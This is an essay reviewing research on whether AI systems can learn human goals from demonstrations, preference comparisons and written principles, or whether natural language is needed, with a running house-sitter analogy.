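A learner can get more information by watching the same person in different circumstances. If the sitter visits while the decorators are in the kitchen and finds the owner in the study, the sitter can rule out that the owner mainly wanted to avoid the study. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to recover a person's rewards up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments and the model of how people choose is correct. The learner may also be able to influence what it sees. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies learners that act alongside the person, and proves that ideal environments for learning rewards exist in this setting.

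Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment in which researchers used demonstrations to train simulated four-legged "ants" to walk, then disabled two of their legs. An ant trained to imitate the demonstrations failed completely. Another method tried to learn the reward separately from the workings of the environment, and its ant used that reward to learn to crawl. That method is guaranteed to find the right reward only under restrictive conditions, including that actions always have predictable results.

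Demonstrations can convey goals with some of the structure that words like "and" and "never" provide. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) use demonstrations to learn an automaton, which is a set of stages with rules for moving between them. In one of their examples, an underwater robot has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, without touching any coral. This goal depends on where the robot has already been, so an automaton can express it but a reward based only on the robot's current position can't. The robot can also use the automaton in new places where the fish move around.

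But the method guarantees that the robot will avoid the coral only because its designers build such safety rules into the learning process. Recordings of robots that never touched coral don't show whether touching it was forbidden, so the designers had to state the prohibition separately. They used a formal language to do this, so the example supports the need for a structured channel for stating rules more than the need for natural language.

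### Teaching as a game

All of these methods can assume that the person doesn't know anyone is learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that acting as if no one is learning is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. They would teach better by pointing these things out and letting the robot ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

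They therefore define cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a game for two players. The human knows θ, which describes what they want, while the robot knows only how likely each possible θ is. Both can act and see what the other does, and both receive the same reward:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, and the two *a*'s are the actions of the human and the robot. Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone rewarding teaching or learning directly.

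In one example, the human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes the human is doing the best they can would conclude that θ is between 0.5 and 1, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. But if the human makes one of each, they lose only 0.02, and a robot that expects to be taught will infer that they want a mixture. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gains about 4 points overall.

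Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree with LaCroix about the cause of misalignment, which they write comes entirely, in AI, from the information asymmetry between principal and agent. But the human in this game removes this asymmetry by making a staple. The human's actions could also include sentences, but the game's definition doesn't require them.

The staple works as a message only if the robot interprets it as one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best strategies for players who can coordinate perfectly in advance, which people would normally do by talking. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) reduces the need for advance coordination. It gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant, each learning separately, to reach nearly optimal joint strategies through repeated interaction. The human turns private information into an action, and the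 assistant turns that action into a response, as in the game with the red and blue lids.

These games can be very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the planning as intractable while a robot is operating, and gives exact solutions only for problems where the robot can resolve its uncertainty in one step. The original game also assumes that the human knows θ and that θ never changes, so it doesn't cover people who are unsure what they want or change their minds.

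### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, tested whether people really do change their behaviour in order to teach. They assume that someone who is merely doing a task takes efficient routes. Someone who is showing it thinks about what an observer would conclude, and chooses a route *j* with probability

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

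*P*<sub>obs</sub> is the probability an observer would assign to the true reward function *R* after seeing the route, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative routes. Suppose one route would leave the observer 90 per cent sure of *R* and another would leave them 70 per cent sure. The teacher takes the first route 56 per cent of the time when α is 1, and 78 per cent when α is 5.

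In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who wasn't told where the goal was, did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one route revealed the destination earlier than the others. People showing a partner the goal took that route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. The people showing the goal did this even though reaching it was enough to identify it.

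The second experiment was a better test of teaching what somebody values. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour could be safe or make the player lose 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Those doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. Those demonstrating it went out of their way to walk on several safe colours and looped back and forth between them. They revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. The two groups won about the same number of points.

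Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which recovered the true rewards more accurately from the routes of people who were showing. The program wasn't designed to recognise teaching, so demonstrations meant to teach can be more informative even when the learner doesn't treat them as teaching.

This weakens the argument that behaviour is too ambiguous, because much of the ambiguity comes from watching people who aren't trying to communicate. An owner who reaches for the cellar door, stops and walks away tells the sitter more than one who walks past. But the experiments involved only three yes-or-no facts about colours, very little compared with an owner's wishes for a whole house.

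### Proxies, speed and high stakes

LaCroix's other objections to learning from behaviour concern how well it works and how many resources it takes, rather than whether it's possible. One is that behaviour is only a proxy for values. People eat things they wish they hadn't, and buy things they don't want. But what people say is a proxy too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Watching him eat would have revealed something his request left out. This objection favours language only if words are a better proxy than behaviour, which probably depends on the goal.

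LaCroix also objects that inverse reinforcement learning falsely assumes that people behave optimally. The earliest methods did assume this, but many later ones allow for random mistakes. Systematic mistakes are still a serious problem, as Skalse and Abate's results show, but a better model of people can reduce it. LaCroix adds that the computation needed grows disproportionately with the size of the problem. This is also a drawback, but the Google Maps project shows that it's sometimes manageable.

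LaCroix's point that watching takes longer than asking, perhaps too long when the stakes are high, is more persuasive. The delay matters less if the learning can happen in advance. A robot can study records of past missions before it goes near a reef, and an owner can hold a fire drill. But an owner can't rehearse every emergency, and saying "if there's a fire, get the cat out first" takes two seconds, so doing without language may well be impractical in such cases.

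LaCroix's last point is that values change, so whatever a system learned in advance goes out of date. Written instructions have the same weakness. A note the owner left in January may be wrong by June, and the sitter will find out only if the owner updates it or the sitter notices that the owner now does things differently. Keeping up with changing values requires ongoing communication, which the owner can provide by talking or by continuing to show the sitter what to do.

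## Experiments that compare telling with showing

Researchers have compared telling with showing by giving the same task to teachers who could only talk and teachers who could only act. The teacher and learner in these experiments want the same outcome, so the results are evidence about how well each method conveys information, but not about whether it can change what anyone wants.

### Simple and complicated rules

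*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) paired strangers online as teacher and learner in a collecting game. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a figure around a screen and pick up objects, some of which earned a point while others lost one. The objects were pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Both players could see these features, but only the teacher could see the points. After each round, some teachers typed messages to the learner, and others played the round again while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner said which of the eight kinds of object earned a point.

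Sumers and colleagues scored each rule's complexity as 1, 4 or 6. The score is roughly the number of terms in the shortest formula for the rule. "Blue is good" has one term, and "solid and pink, or hollow and blue" has four. Rules that scored 6 involved all three features.

Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners who received messages did better overall than those who received demonstrations. Both groups did worse as the rules became more complex, but the advantage of messages grew. In Sumers and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of judging an object correctly were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the middle ones and 3.6 times for the hardest.

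Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, the learner might decide that all triangles, and only triangles, were good. The effect was weak, but a sitter could easily make the same mistake about when the owner wants the windows open.

This is some of the best evidence for LaCroix's view that language matters more as goals become more complicated. But the demonstrations may not have been very good. In a second experiment with the same game, 75 per cent of demonstrations earned the highest score available in that round, so most teachers seem to have been trying to score well. That isn't always the best way to teach, because a teacher who collects the five good objects in one corner doesn't show what the bad ones look like. The people in Ho and colleagues' experiment deliberately made their demonstrations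 informative, and demonstrations like theirs might have narrowed the gap.

People can also learn to demonstrate better. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, found in simulations that variations in the path, timing or angle of contact cut a robot's later success by an average of 70 percentage points, even though every demonstration completed the task. In a study with 20 participants, they then trained novices to give more useful demonstrations. Two months later, with no further training, robots taught by the trained participants still succeeded more often on new tasks, by 24 points when avoiding obstacles and by 39 points when handling unfamiliar fruit. Differences between telling and showing therefore partly reflect how skilled people are at each, and most adults have had far more practice explaining things in words than demonstrating them to a robot.

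### What the teacher can see

In their second experiment, with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues hid the colours, shapes and fills from half of the teachers. These teachers could see which objects were good, but not what the objects looked like to the learner.

Hiding the objects' features from the teachers made little difference to those who demonstrated, because they could still collect the good objects. But it severely hampered those who wrote messages. They could no longer write "solid pink", so they described positions instead, as in "top left the top 2 are negative". Those descriptions helped with the round just played, but the objects were in different places in the next one. With the simplest rules, all the groups eventually learned which objects were good, although pairs who relied on messages about positions scored less while learning than pairs who used demonstrations. With rules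 of medium complexity, messages worked well only if the teacher could see the features.

An earlier version of the game shows the same pattern more starkly. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, used objects worth between −10 and 10 points, with circles good, triangles worthless and squares bad. An object's colour affected how good or bad it was. These are the average scores of the 164 pairs:

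| | Teacher saw the colours and shapes | Teacher saw only the points |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrations** | 98 | 105 |
| **Messages** | 100 | 59 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59. So when teachers couldn't see what the learners saw, their messages didn't improve the learners' average score. People who played alone but could see the points averaged 168 out of a possible 186.

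Messages and demonstrations also taught different things. The most valuable objects included circles of a particular colour, such as pink. Learners who watched demonstrations picked up that circles were good, but only learners whose teachers could write about colours and shapes learned to value pink circles highly enough. But many of these teachers wrote about the best objects first and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations to give the general idea, then using words to correct the details.

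These results count against LaCroix's claim that language becomes more important as common ground shrinks. When the teacher couldn't see the features, the teacher and learner had less common ground, and the messages became useless. The demonstrations kept working because both players could still see where the objects were and which ones the teacher collected.

LaCroix can reasonably reply that the learners couldn't answer the teacher. In an ordinary conversation, a learner could type "the one you liked was a pink circle", giving the teacher the words they needed. Sumers and colleagues themselves note that one-way messages prevented people from repairing misunderstandings. Neither experiment allowed two-way conversation, which may be a large part of what makes language useful when people share little.

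### Teaching between neural networks

People who play these games already know words like "pink" and "circle", so it is unclear whether messages work better because of something about messages in general or because English supplied the right words. To address this, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, trained neural networks that started with no language.

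Their game also uses coloured shapes. Each colour and each shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of the two. The teacher knows all the values. The student sees three objects and has to choose the most valuable, but the teacher doesn't know which three they will be, so it has to send something that will help with any three.

Some teachers sent up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, and the networks had to develop meanings for these symbols during training. Others sent two demonstrations, each consisting of three objects and the teacher's choice among them. Yu and colleagues then tested the pairs on sets of values that weren't used in training.

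Students who received demonstrations did better than those who received messages when there were three colours and three shapes, but worse when there were four, five or six of each. At six, performance fell only slightly for students who received messages but kept declining for those who received demonstrations.

Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because there are far more possible demonstrations than general facts to convey. Three colours and three shapes give 84 possible sets of three objects, and six of each give 7,140, while the number of colours and shapes to describe rises only from six to 12. A message that means something like "red and blue are good" helps with many sets.

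A shortage of training examples may partly explain the result for the easiest game. With three colours and three shapes, there are only 36 ways to assign the values, and the networks trained on about 29 of them. The pairs using messages did well on those and worse on the rest, which suggests that they had partly memorised the training cases.

The two channels also had different capacities. Ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80 can carry about 63 bits, while two demonstrations chosen from 7,140 can carry only about 25, even in the largest game. Yu and colleagues report that the same pattern held when they changed the number of symbols and demonstrations. They point out that five demonstrations can form more distinct signals than five symbols in the game with four colours and four shapes, so the number of signals doesn't explain why messages did better.

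Messages also depended less on how much the teacher had learned. When Yu and colleagues trained the networks on only 5 per cent of the possible value assignments, students who received demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who received messages did well above chance. The teacher used only two different messages, so each must have stood for something general, since two messages can't identify hundreds of separate cases.

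The experiment supports the idea that conveying complicated goals requires a channel that can refer to general features. But none of these messages were in a natural language, so it also shows that such a channel can have this advantage over demonstrations without resembling English.

### Instructions and descriptions

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied when instructions are more useful and when descriptions are. An instruction, such as "Close the kitchen window", is about one action, while a description, such as "I hate draughts", is about what the speaker wants.

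In one example, a guide advises tourists on picking mushrooms. Green mushrooms are worth 2, red ones 0 and blue ones −2. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1, and solid colours make no difference. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom. The guide can see the first patch and gives the tourist one piece of advice, but doesn't go along to later patches.

The value of a piece of advice *u* depends on how many patches the tourist will visit:

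$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

*H* is the number of patches, *U*<sub>present</sub> is how well the tourist can expect to do in the first patch after hearing the advice, and *U*<sub>future</sub> is how well they can expect to do in a random later patch. When *H* is 1, only the first patch matters. As *H* grows, the tourist acts alone more of the time, and the later patches count for more.

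Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). The guide could give the instruction "take the spotted red one", which earns 1 point straight away. But only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and if the tourist picks at random in the others, the instruction is worth an average of 0.25 per later patch. Alternatively, the guide could say "green mushrooms are worth 2". This is no help in the first patch, where a random pick is worth −0.33 on average. But about three quarters of patches have a green mushroom, so the description is worth 1.29 per later patch. The average value per patch works out as follows:

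| Patches visited | "Take the spotted red one" | "Green mushrooms are worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

The instruction is better for a tourist who picks one mushroom with the guide beside them, and the description is better for one who will later forage alone. The difference is smaller if the guide can choose any description, because "spotted mushrooms are worth 1" would also lead the tourist to the best mushroom in this patch. Instructions have a bigger advantage in the first patch when it has more mushrooms, because a single feature is then less likely to identify the best one.

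Sumers and colleagues tested whether people give advice this way by having 99 participants act as guides, and collected 2,772 pieces of advice. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four. They also tended to give true descriptions, even when an exaggeration such as "spotted mushrooms are worth 2" would have led the tourist to pick better mushrooms.

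Sumers and colleagues then tested several programs that learned from this advice. One took the advice literally and earned an average of 0.79 in later patches, where perfect choices would have earned 1.75. Another also estimated how far ahead the guide was thinking and what values would have led them to give that advice, and it earned 0.94. The improvement came entirely from instructions, where this reasoning added 0.42 on average, while for descriptions it made the results slightly worse.

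So an instruction has much the same weakness as a demonstration. Both cover a single case, and the learner has to infer the reason behind it to know what to do in other cases. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, an earlier simulation of the same game by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), shows that a learner that treats a remark about one patch as general advice can do worse than one that takes it literally. Using words therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity of behaviour unless the words also convey the reason behind it.

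Descriptions have one clear advantage over demonstrations. The guide can tell the tourist about green mushrooms even when there are none in the patch, while a demonstrator would have to wait for one to appear. The participants in this experiment chose their advice from drop-down menus with 25 options, but a set of 25 picture cards could have worked as well, because the guide needs only a sign for "green" and a sign for its value.

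### Robots that learn from people

Showing sometimes works at least as well as telling, even for fairly abstract rules. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) showed 35 people eight pictures of boxes packed with red, green and blue blocks. The arrangements followed 12 rules, which the participants had to work out. Each participant then packed eight boxes the same way, described the patterns in ordinary English and, after a short introduction to a formal notation, wrote the rules in that notation.

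A program inferred rules from the boxes that the participants had packed. It kept a rule only if all eight boxes followed it and randomly placed blocks would probably not have done so. These are the average percentages of participants from whom Cuellar and colleagues recovered each kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Demonstrations | English | Formal notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where one colour goes relative to another | 100 | 94 | 83 |
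| Blocks touch others of the same colour | 100 | 83 | 20 |
| Blocks fit into corners | 90 | 63 | 7 |
| Blocks are inside the box | 80 | 3 | 2 |

Participants agreed that an arrangement based on their demonstrations matched what they had been doing, but disagreed that an arrangement based on their formal rules matched it.

The formal notation did badly partly because people had only just learned it, so the study doesn't show that formal languages can't express such rules. The program used that same notation to represent what it inferred. English did worse than demonstrations partly because hardly anyone wrote that the blocks should go inside the box, presumably since it seemed too obvious to mention. A human packer would have assumed it. Without those three rules, the averages are 97 per cent for demonstrations and 80 per cent for English.

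Demonstrations still have an advantage. Some participants wrote, for example, that blocks were "clustering" around a corner, which could mean that they touched the walls or were just near them. The boxes they packed were less ambiguous. However, the researchers had designed the program to look for this kind of rule, and the percentages don't count any wrong rules that it added.

The contrast with the collecting game shows that the success of a demonstration depends heavily on the learner. Cuellar and colleagues' program checked an average of about 49,000 possible rules for each participant, and could keep several at once. The human learners had to remember a few seconds of movement, and often settled for a rule that was too simple. Demonstrations may therefore work much better for machines than for people, as long as the machines already have suitable concepts, such as "touching" and "inside".

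The learner matters just as much when people use words. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. A robot might pick up a mug when the instruction names the mug and the bin it belongs in, but fail when someone asks it to clear the table so that they can work there. Xu and Wu also found that people leave more unsaid as tasks get longer. People therefore rely most on the listener to fill in the gaps in complicated tasks, where LaCroix expects language to help most.

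Several recent systems combine telling with showing. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. When a person guides the arm along a curved route and says "stay away", the words don't specify what to avoid, and the route could mean that the robot should avoid a laptop, keep close to the person, or both. Together, they suggest that it should stay away from the laptop.

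Hwang and colleagues used a language model to infer what an unclear instruction meant by comparing the demonstrated route with the shortest one. In a test with six simple preferences, it found the intended meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. When the instructions were clear, the system used them to work out which details of the scene mattered, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that didn't use the words in this way. It also outperformed that method on a real robot.

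Demonstrations can also fill in what an instruction leaves out. In one simulated test in *JEDI* (2026), the instruction didn't specify the order in which a robot should handle some objects. The robot followed the demonstrated order in 84.1 per cent of attempts.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use words in the opposite direction, from the robot to the person. They start from the fact that people can't attend to everything at once. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may carry it at varying distances from a laptop, even though they would rather keep it well away. Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature of a route its own measure of attention:

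$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

τ is the route, φ<sub>*i*</sub> measures a feature of it such as the distance from the laptop, θ<sub>*i*</sub> is how much the person cares about that feature, and β<sub>*i*</sub> is how carefully they attended to it. Only the product of β<sub>*i*</sub> and θ<sub>*i*</sub> affects what the person does. A person who cares a lot (θ = 2) but hardly pays attention (β = 0.1) therefore behaves exactly like one who cares a little (θ = 0.2) and pays full attention (β = 1), and no number of demonstrations of this kind can tell them apart.

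The robot looks for features that probably matter but vary a lot between demonstrations. It tells the person something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after watching the robot's attempt.

Language helps here, but only a little. The sentence directs the person's attention to the laptop, and the person answers with a demonstration. A light shining on the laptop might have worked too, at least for a feature that the robot can point at.

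### From efficiency to necessity

Each of these experiments limited the teaching, to ten rounds, two demonstrations or eight boxes, and measured how much a learner could pick up within that limit. A channel that taught less within the limit may still teach as much if the teaching continues.

In Sumers and colleagues' 2023 game, only four of the eight kinds of object were good. A teacher who collected all four kinds during the ten rounds and never touched the others would have shown the learner the entire rule. The demonstrations contained too little information because of how teachers chose them, and learners didn't always use all of that information.

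The evidence for LaCroix would be stronger if learners stopped improving short of what language achieves, however many demonstrations they received. Yu and colleagues found something like this in the game with four colours and four shapes, where two well-chosen demonstrations worked about as well as any larger number they tried, and longer messages did better. But demonstrations could have conveyed more. The game has only 560 possible sets of three objects, so a teacher who demonstrated the best choice in every one would have given the student a complete list of answers. The networks probably levelled off because of how they learned.

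The successes of demonstration are also weak evidence against LaCroix. The people in these experiments all read the rules of the game in English and could have talked to each other if the researchers had let them, so they meet LaCroix's condition as worded. Yu and colleagues' networks don't meet it, unless their code counts as a language. But the pairs that taught by demonstration did best on a task with only three colours and three shapes, and LaCroix grants that simple channels can be enough for simple goals.

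Language also fell far short of perfect alignment. Even when the teachers in the 2020 game could see the colours and shapes, their learners averaged 100 points, compared with 168 for people who could see the points for themselves. Some of that gap is due to the early rounds, before the learners had received much teaching. LaCroix's definition of robust alignment requires a standard that the learner must reach, given the stakes involved. None of the experiments set one, so they rank the channels without showing whether any of them is good enough.

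The most useful evidence for LaCroix is how the difficulty grows. In Yu and colleagues' game, doubling the number of colours and shapes multiplied the number of situations a student might face by 85. If the situations in a house multiply in the same way, an owner who could only demonstrate would not have time to cover them all, and the sitter would have to be very good at generalising. This makes it plausible that demonstration alone is impracticable for complicated goals. But the networks avoided much of the problem with a code they had made up themselves, so the result is a reason to want signs for general features, whether or not those signs belong to a natural language.

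## Preference comparisons and written principles in training language models

Many people can recognise a well-kept living room but can't keep one or say what makes it good. A sitter could still learn from such an owner by showing them pairs of photographs and asking which room looks better. *PrefO2O* (2026) points out that comparisons like this are often easier to give than demonstrations, because the person only has to pick the better of two attempts rather than get every movement right. AI companies train language models partly on comparisons and partly on written principles, so these models give us a chance to see what each adds to the other.

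### From choices to a reward function

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one or two seconds, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices. The agent then learned to behave in ways the reward model scored highly, which produced new clips for the person to compare.

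To predict a choice, the reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for clips A and B are *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(R_A)}{\exp(R_A) + \exp(R_B)}$$

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952. It is Jeon and colleagues' formula for choices with only two options and β set to 1. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

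Suppose the clips show a robot dusting the owner's piano, and the reward model gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 0.5. The gap of 1.5 means the model predicts an 82 per cent chance that the owner will choose A. Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the owner's actual choice. If the owner chooses A, the penalty is 0.20. If the owner chooses B, the penalty is 1.70, and changing the totals to 1.5 for A and 1 for B would reduce it to 0.97. Thousands of small corrections like this one produce a reward function fitted to the owner's choices.

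People sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that any answer was random. This lowers the predicted probability of choosing A from 82 to 79 per cent, and means that the model never gives any choice a probability above 95 per cent. The predictions depend only on the gap between the totals, so adding 10 to both would leave them unchanged, which is one of the harmless ambiguities.

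The method needed little human time. Agents learned most of the standard tasks, without access to the official score, from between 15 minutes and five hours of comparisons by non-experts. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to write a reward function for a backflip by hand, and a person can't easily demonstrate one with a body that isn't shaped like a human's, but the method only required them to recognise a backflip when they saw one.

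### One set of choices, two principles

Comparisons can be as ambiguous as demonstrations. Suppose the owner reads pairs of draft messages to the neighbours and picks the better draft in each pair. The chosen drafts are always warm and detailed, while the rejected ones are always curt and brief. A reward model could give points for warmth, for detail or for both:

| Points for warmth | Points for detail | Predicted chance of the owner's actual choices | Predicted chance of choosing a warm, brief draft over a curt, detailed one |
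|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three reward functions fit the owner's choices equally well, and a thousand more pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them. But they imply completely different preferences for cases where a message has to be short.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from a real dataset of human preferences. A user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two AI replies politely ask what this means. The annotator, the person judging the replies, preferred the longer one and wrote that the reason was tone. The shorter reply asked the user to rephrase the message "in English", which struck the annotator as dismissive and "a little snarky". Without that written reason, the obvious explanation would be that the longer reply was more thorough,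 and a model trained to prefer thorough replies because of this choice would have learned the wrong lesson.

One remedy is to choose the pairs more carefully. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. With the owner's drafts, this method would soon select the warm, brief message and the curt, detailed one for comparison. But it only finds disagreements among the reward models that were trained, and it made the results worse on some tasks.

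The other remedy is to ask the person why they made their choice. This is often faster, and it also works for features that no pair has tested yet. The person needs some way to express their reasons. They could tick one of two boxes to say whether warmth or detail mattered, but it would be much harder for the form's designer to anticipate the annotator's complaint about the word "English".

### How much language is in a comparison?

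A choice between two options carries at most one bit and has no grammar. The clips in the robot experiments contained no words either. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences.

People did use language before the comparisons began. For tasks like the backflip, the researchers started with a goal in English, and they gave the contractors who judged the standard tasks a one- or two-sentence description of each. The contractors then conveyed the goal to the robot, which had no language, through comparisons.

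In other runs, Christiano and colleagues replaced the contractors with a program that always picked the clip with the higher official score. A learner can therefore acquire a goal from comparisons when neither it nor the judge has any language, although somebody had to write the official score first. LaCroix could still dismiss the robots as too simple to count, because a simulated backflip has no serious consequences and it is much easier to judge whether a robot has landed on its feet than what an owner wants from a house.

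Language models learn more complicated goals from comparisons, but they are a worse test of learning without language. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual procedure. Developers first train a language model that can respond to users' questions. They then collect people's choices between replies and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before it learns from people's choices, and the replies people choose between are also text.

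In preference training, a rater marks the better of two written responses. The mark isn't a sentence, but a model that couldn't process text would learn nothing from it. The success of this training therefore doesn't show that alignment can do without language. It also doesn't show that alignment needs language, because a system that can't process text can't be trained this way for comparison.

Comparisons seem to add something that instructions leave out. Lambert writes that the method emerged for problems that are hard to specify, often because people can't express what they prefer, and that its effect on language models largely concerns style and subtle preferences. An owner might be unable to explain why one letter sounds insincere but still pick the better letter every time.

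People's choices can also convey preferences they wouldn't endorse. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, used a language model to check candidate principles against about 13,000 choices from three collections. In one collection, people chose the reply with a numbered list in 73 per cent of the cases where that principle applied. In the other two, they chose the reply that the model considered overly long about 57 per cent of the time. Few people would write "prefer replies that are too long" in a set of instructions, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn that preference.

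### Turning choices back into sentences

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces human judges with a language model guided by written principles. Developers write a constitution, a list of principles such as "do not use offensive language". The model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own replies and to judge which of two replies is better. Training then uses the model's judgements as it would use human choices.

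Findeis and colleagues run this process backwards. They start with people's choices and look for the constitution that would best reproduce them:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n$$

*p*<sub>o</sub> stands for the original choices, and *p*<sub>M</sub>(*c*) stands for the choices a language model *M* makes when it follows the constitution *c*. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match, and *n* is the maximum number of principles allowed.

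The program shows a language model one pair at a time, along with the person's choice, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program then groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs. The program discards principles that don't help predict the choices or that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs, and ranks the rest by how many more choices each predicts correctly than incorrectly.

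It's hard to test whether a constitution helps a model predict ordinary preferences, because language models already share most of them and can predict the choices without one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed people's choices in one collection, so that the reply people had rejected counted as the better one. With no constitution, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27 per cent of the time. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66 per cent of the choices in 65 new pairs. In a larger test, with 324 pairs to derive the constitution and another 324 to test it, the constitution raised agreement from 34 to 61 per cent. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed choices, even with constitutions that GPT-4o had written.

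A few sentences can thus convey much of what was in the choices, if the reader can follow them. But the reader still predicted more than a third of the choices wrongly. Some of these choices were probably inconsistent, since the collection pooled four people's judgements for each pair, and others may have depended on details that no short list would include. Findeis and colleagues call the constitution a "lossy" compression. With little data, it predicted choices better than their fine-tuned reward model, but they expect that a reward model with plenty of data could do better. This suggests that sentences convey a preference more efficiently when there are few examples, while a large number of choices can eventually convey more detail than a short list of sentences.

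Turning choices into sentences doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and even the best one may not contain anyone's real reasons. Findeis and colleagues wrote personal constitutions for two people, one from nine choices and the other from 12. Each constitution helped predict its own person's choices but not the other's. With so few choices, though, they had to test each constitution on the choices that had produced it, so we can't tell whether it would predict that person's future choices.

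Bell and colleagues try to reduce the ambiguity by using annotators' written reasons. They also noticed that comparisons can miss qualities a model already has, because both replies will usually be fine in those respects and the annotator will choose between them on other grounds. In the collection that contained the flurk, only 2.5 per cent of the annotators' reasons mentioned anything related to safety, and 0.7 per cent anything related to fairness. When people in a separate survey described how AI should behave in general, 10.7 per cent mentioned safety and 11.5 per cent fairness.

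A house sitter who never lets the cat out will never produce a photograph of the cat on the road, so no choice between photographs will reveal how strongly the owner feels about the cat being there. The owner could mention it in one sentence, just as the mushroom guide could describe green mushrooms when there were none in the patch. Someone could also stage the photograph, but only after realising that the question might matter.

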